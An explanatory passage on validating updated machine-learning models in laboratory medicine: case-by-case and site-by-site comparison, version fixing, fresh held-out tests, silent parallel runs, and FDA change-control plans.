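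An improved average can hide new failures. Suppose an old model makes 500 mistakes on 10,000 cases and its replacement makes 400. The new model might have corrected 300 of the old mistakes and introduced 200 others. If all 200 occur at a clinic that supplied 1,000 of the cases, the new model gets at least a fifth of that clinic's cases wrong. Developers therefore need to compare the two versions case by case and site by site.

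*Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* recommends fixing the model version for each clinical release and recording the data and software behind it. It also says developers should reassess their performance claims whenever they retrain the model, change a threshold or alter how inputs reach the model. A new threshold changes how many alarms staff receive, even if the model stays the same.

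The fresh test needs labelled cases that the developers did not use for retraining. Feng and colleagues similarly warn that reusing training data for monitoring can invalidate the statistics. A hospital can then run the new version silently beside the old one on the same patients before switching, and keep the old version ready in case it has to switch back.

Having to test every update in full could make a company reluctant to fix known faults. The FDA offers a partial solution in guidance that it finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025. A manufacturer can submit a plan that describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what results it will accept. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time, but it still has to run the tests.
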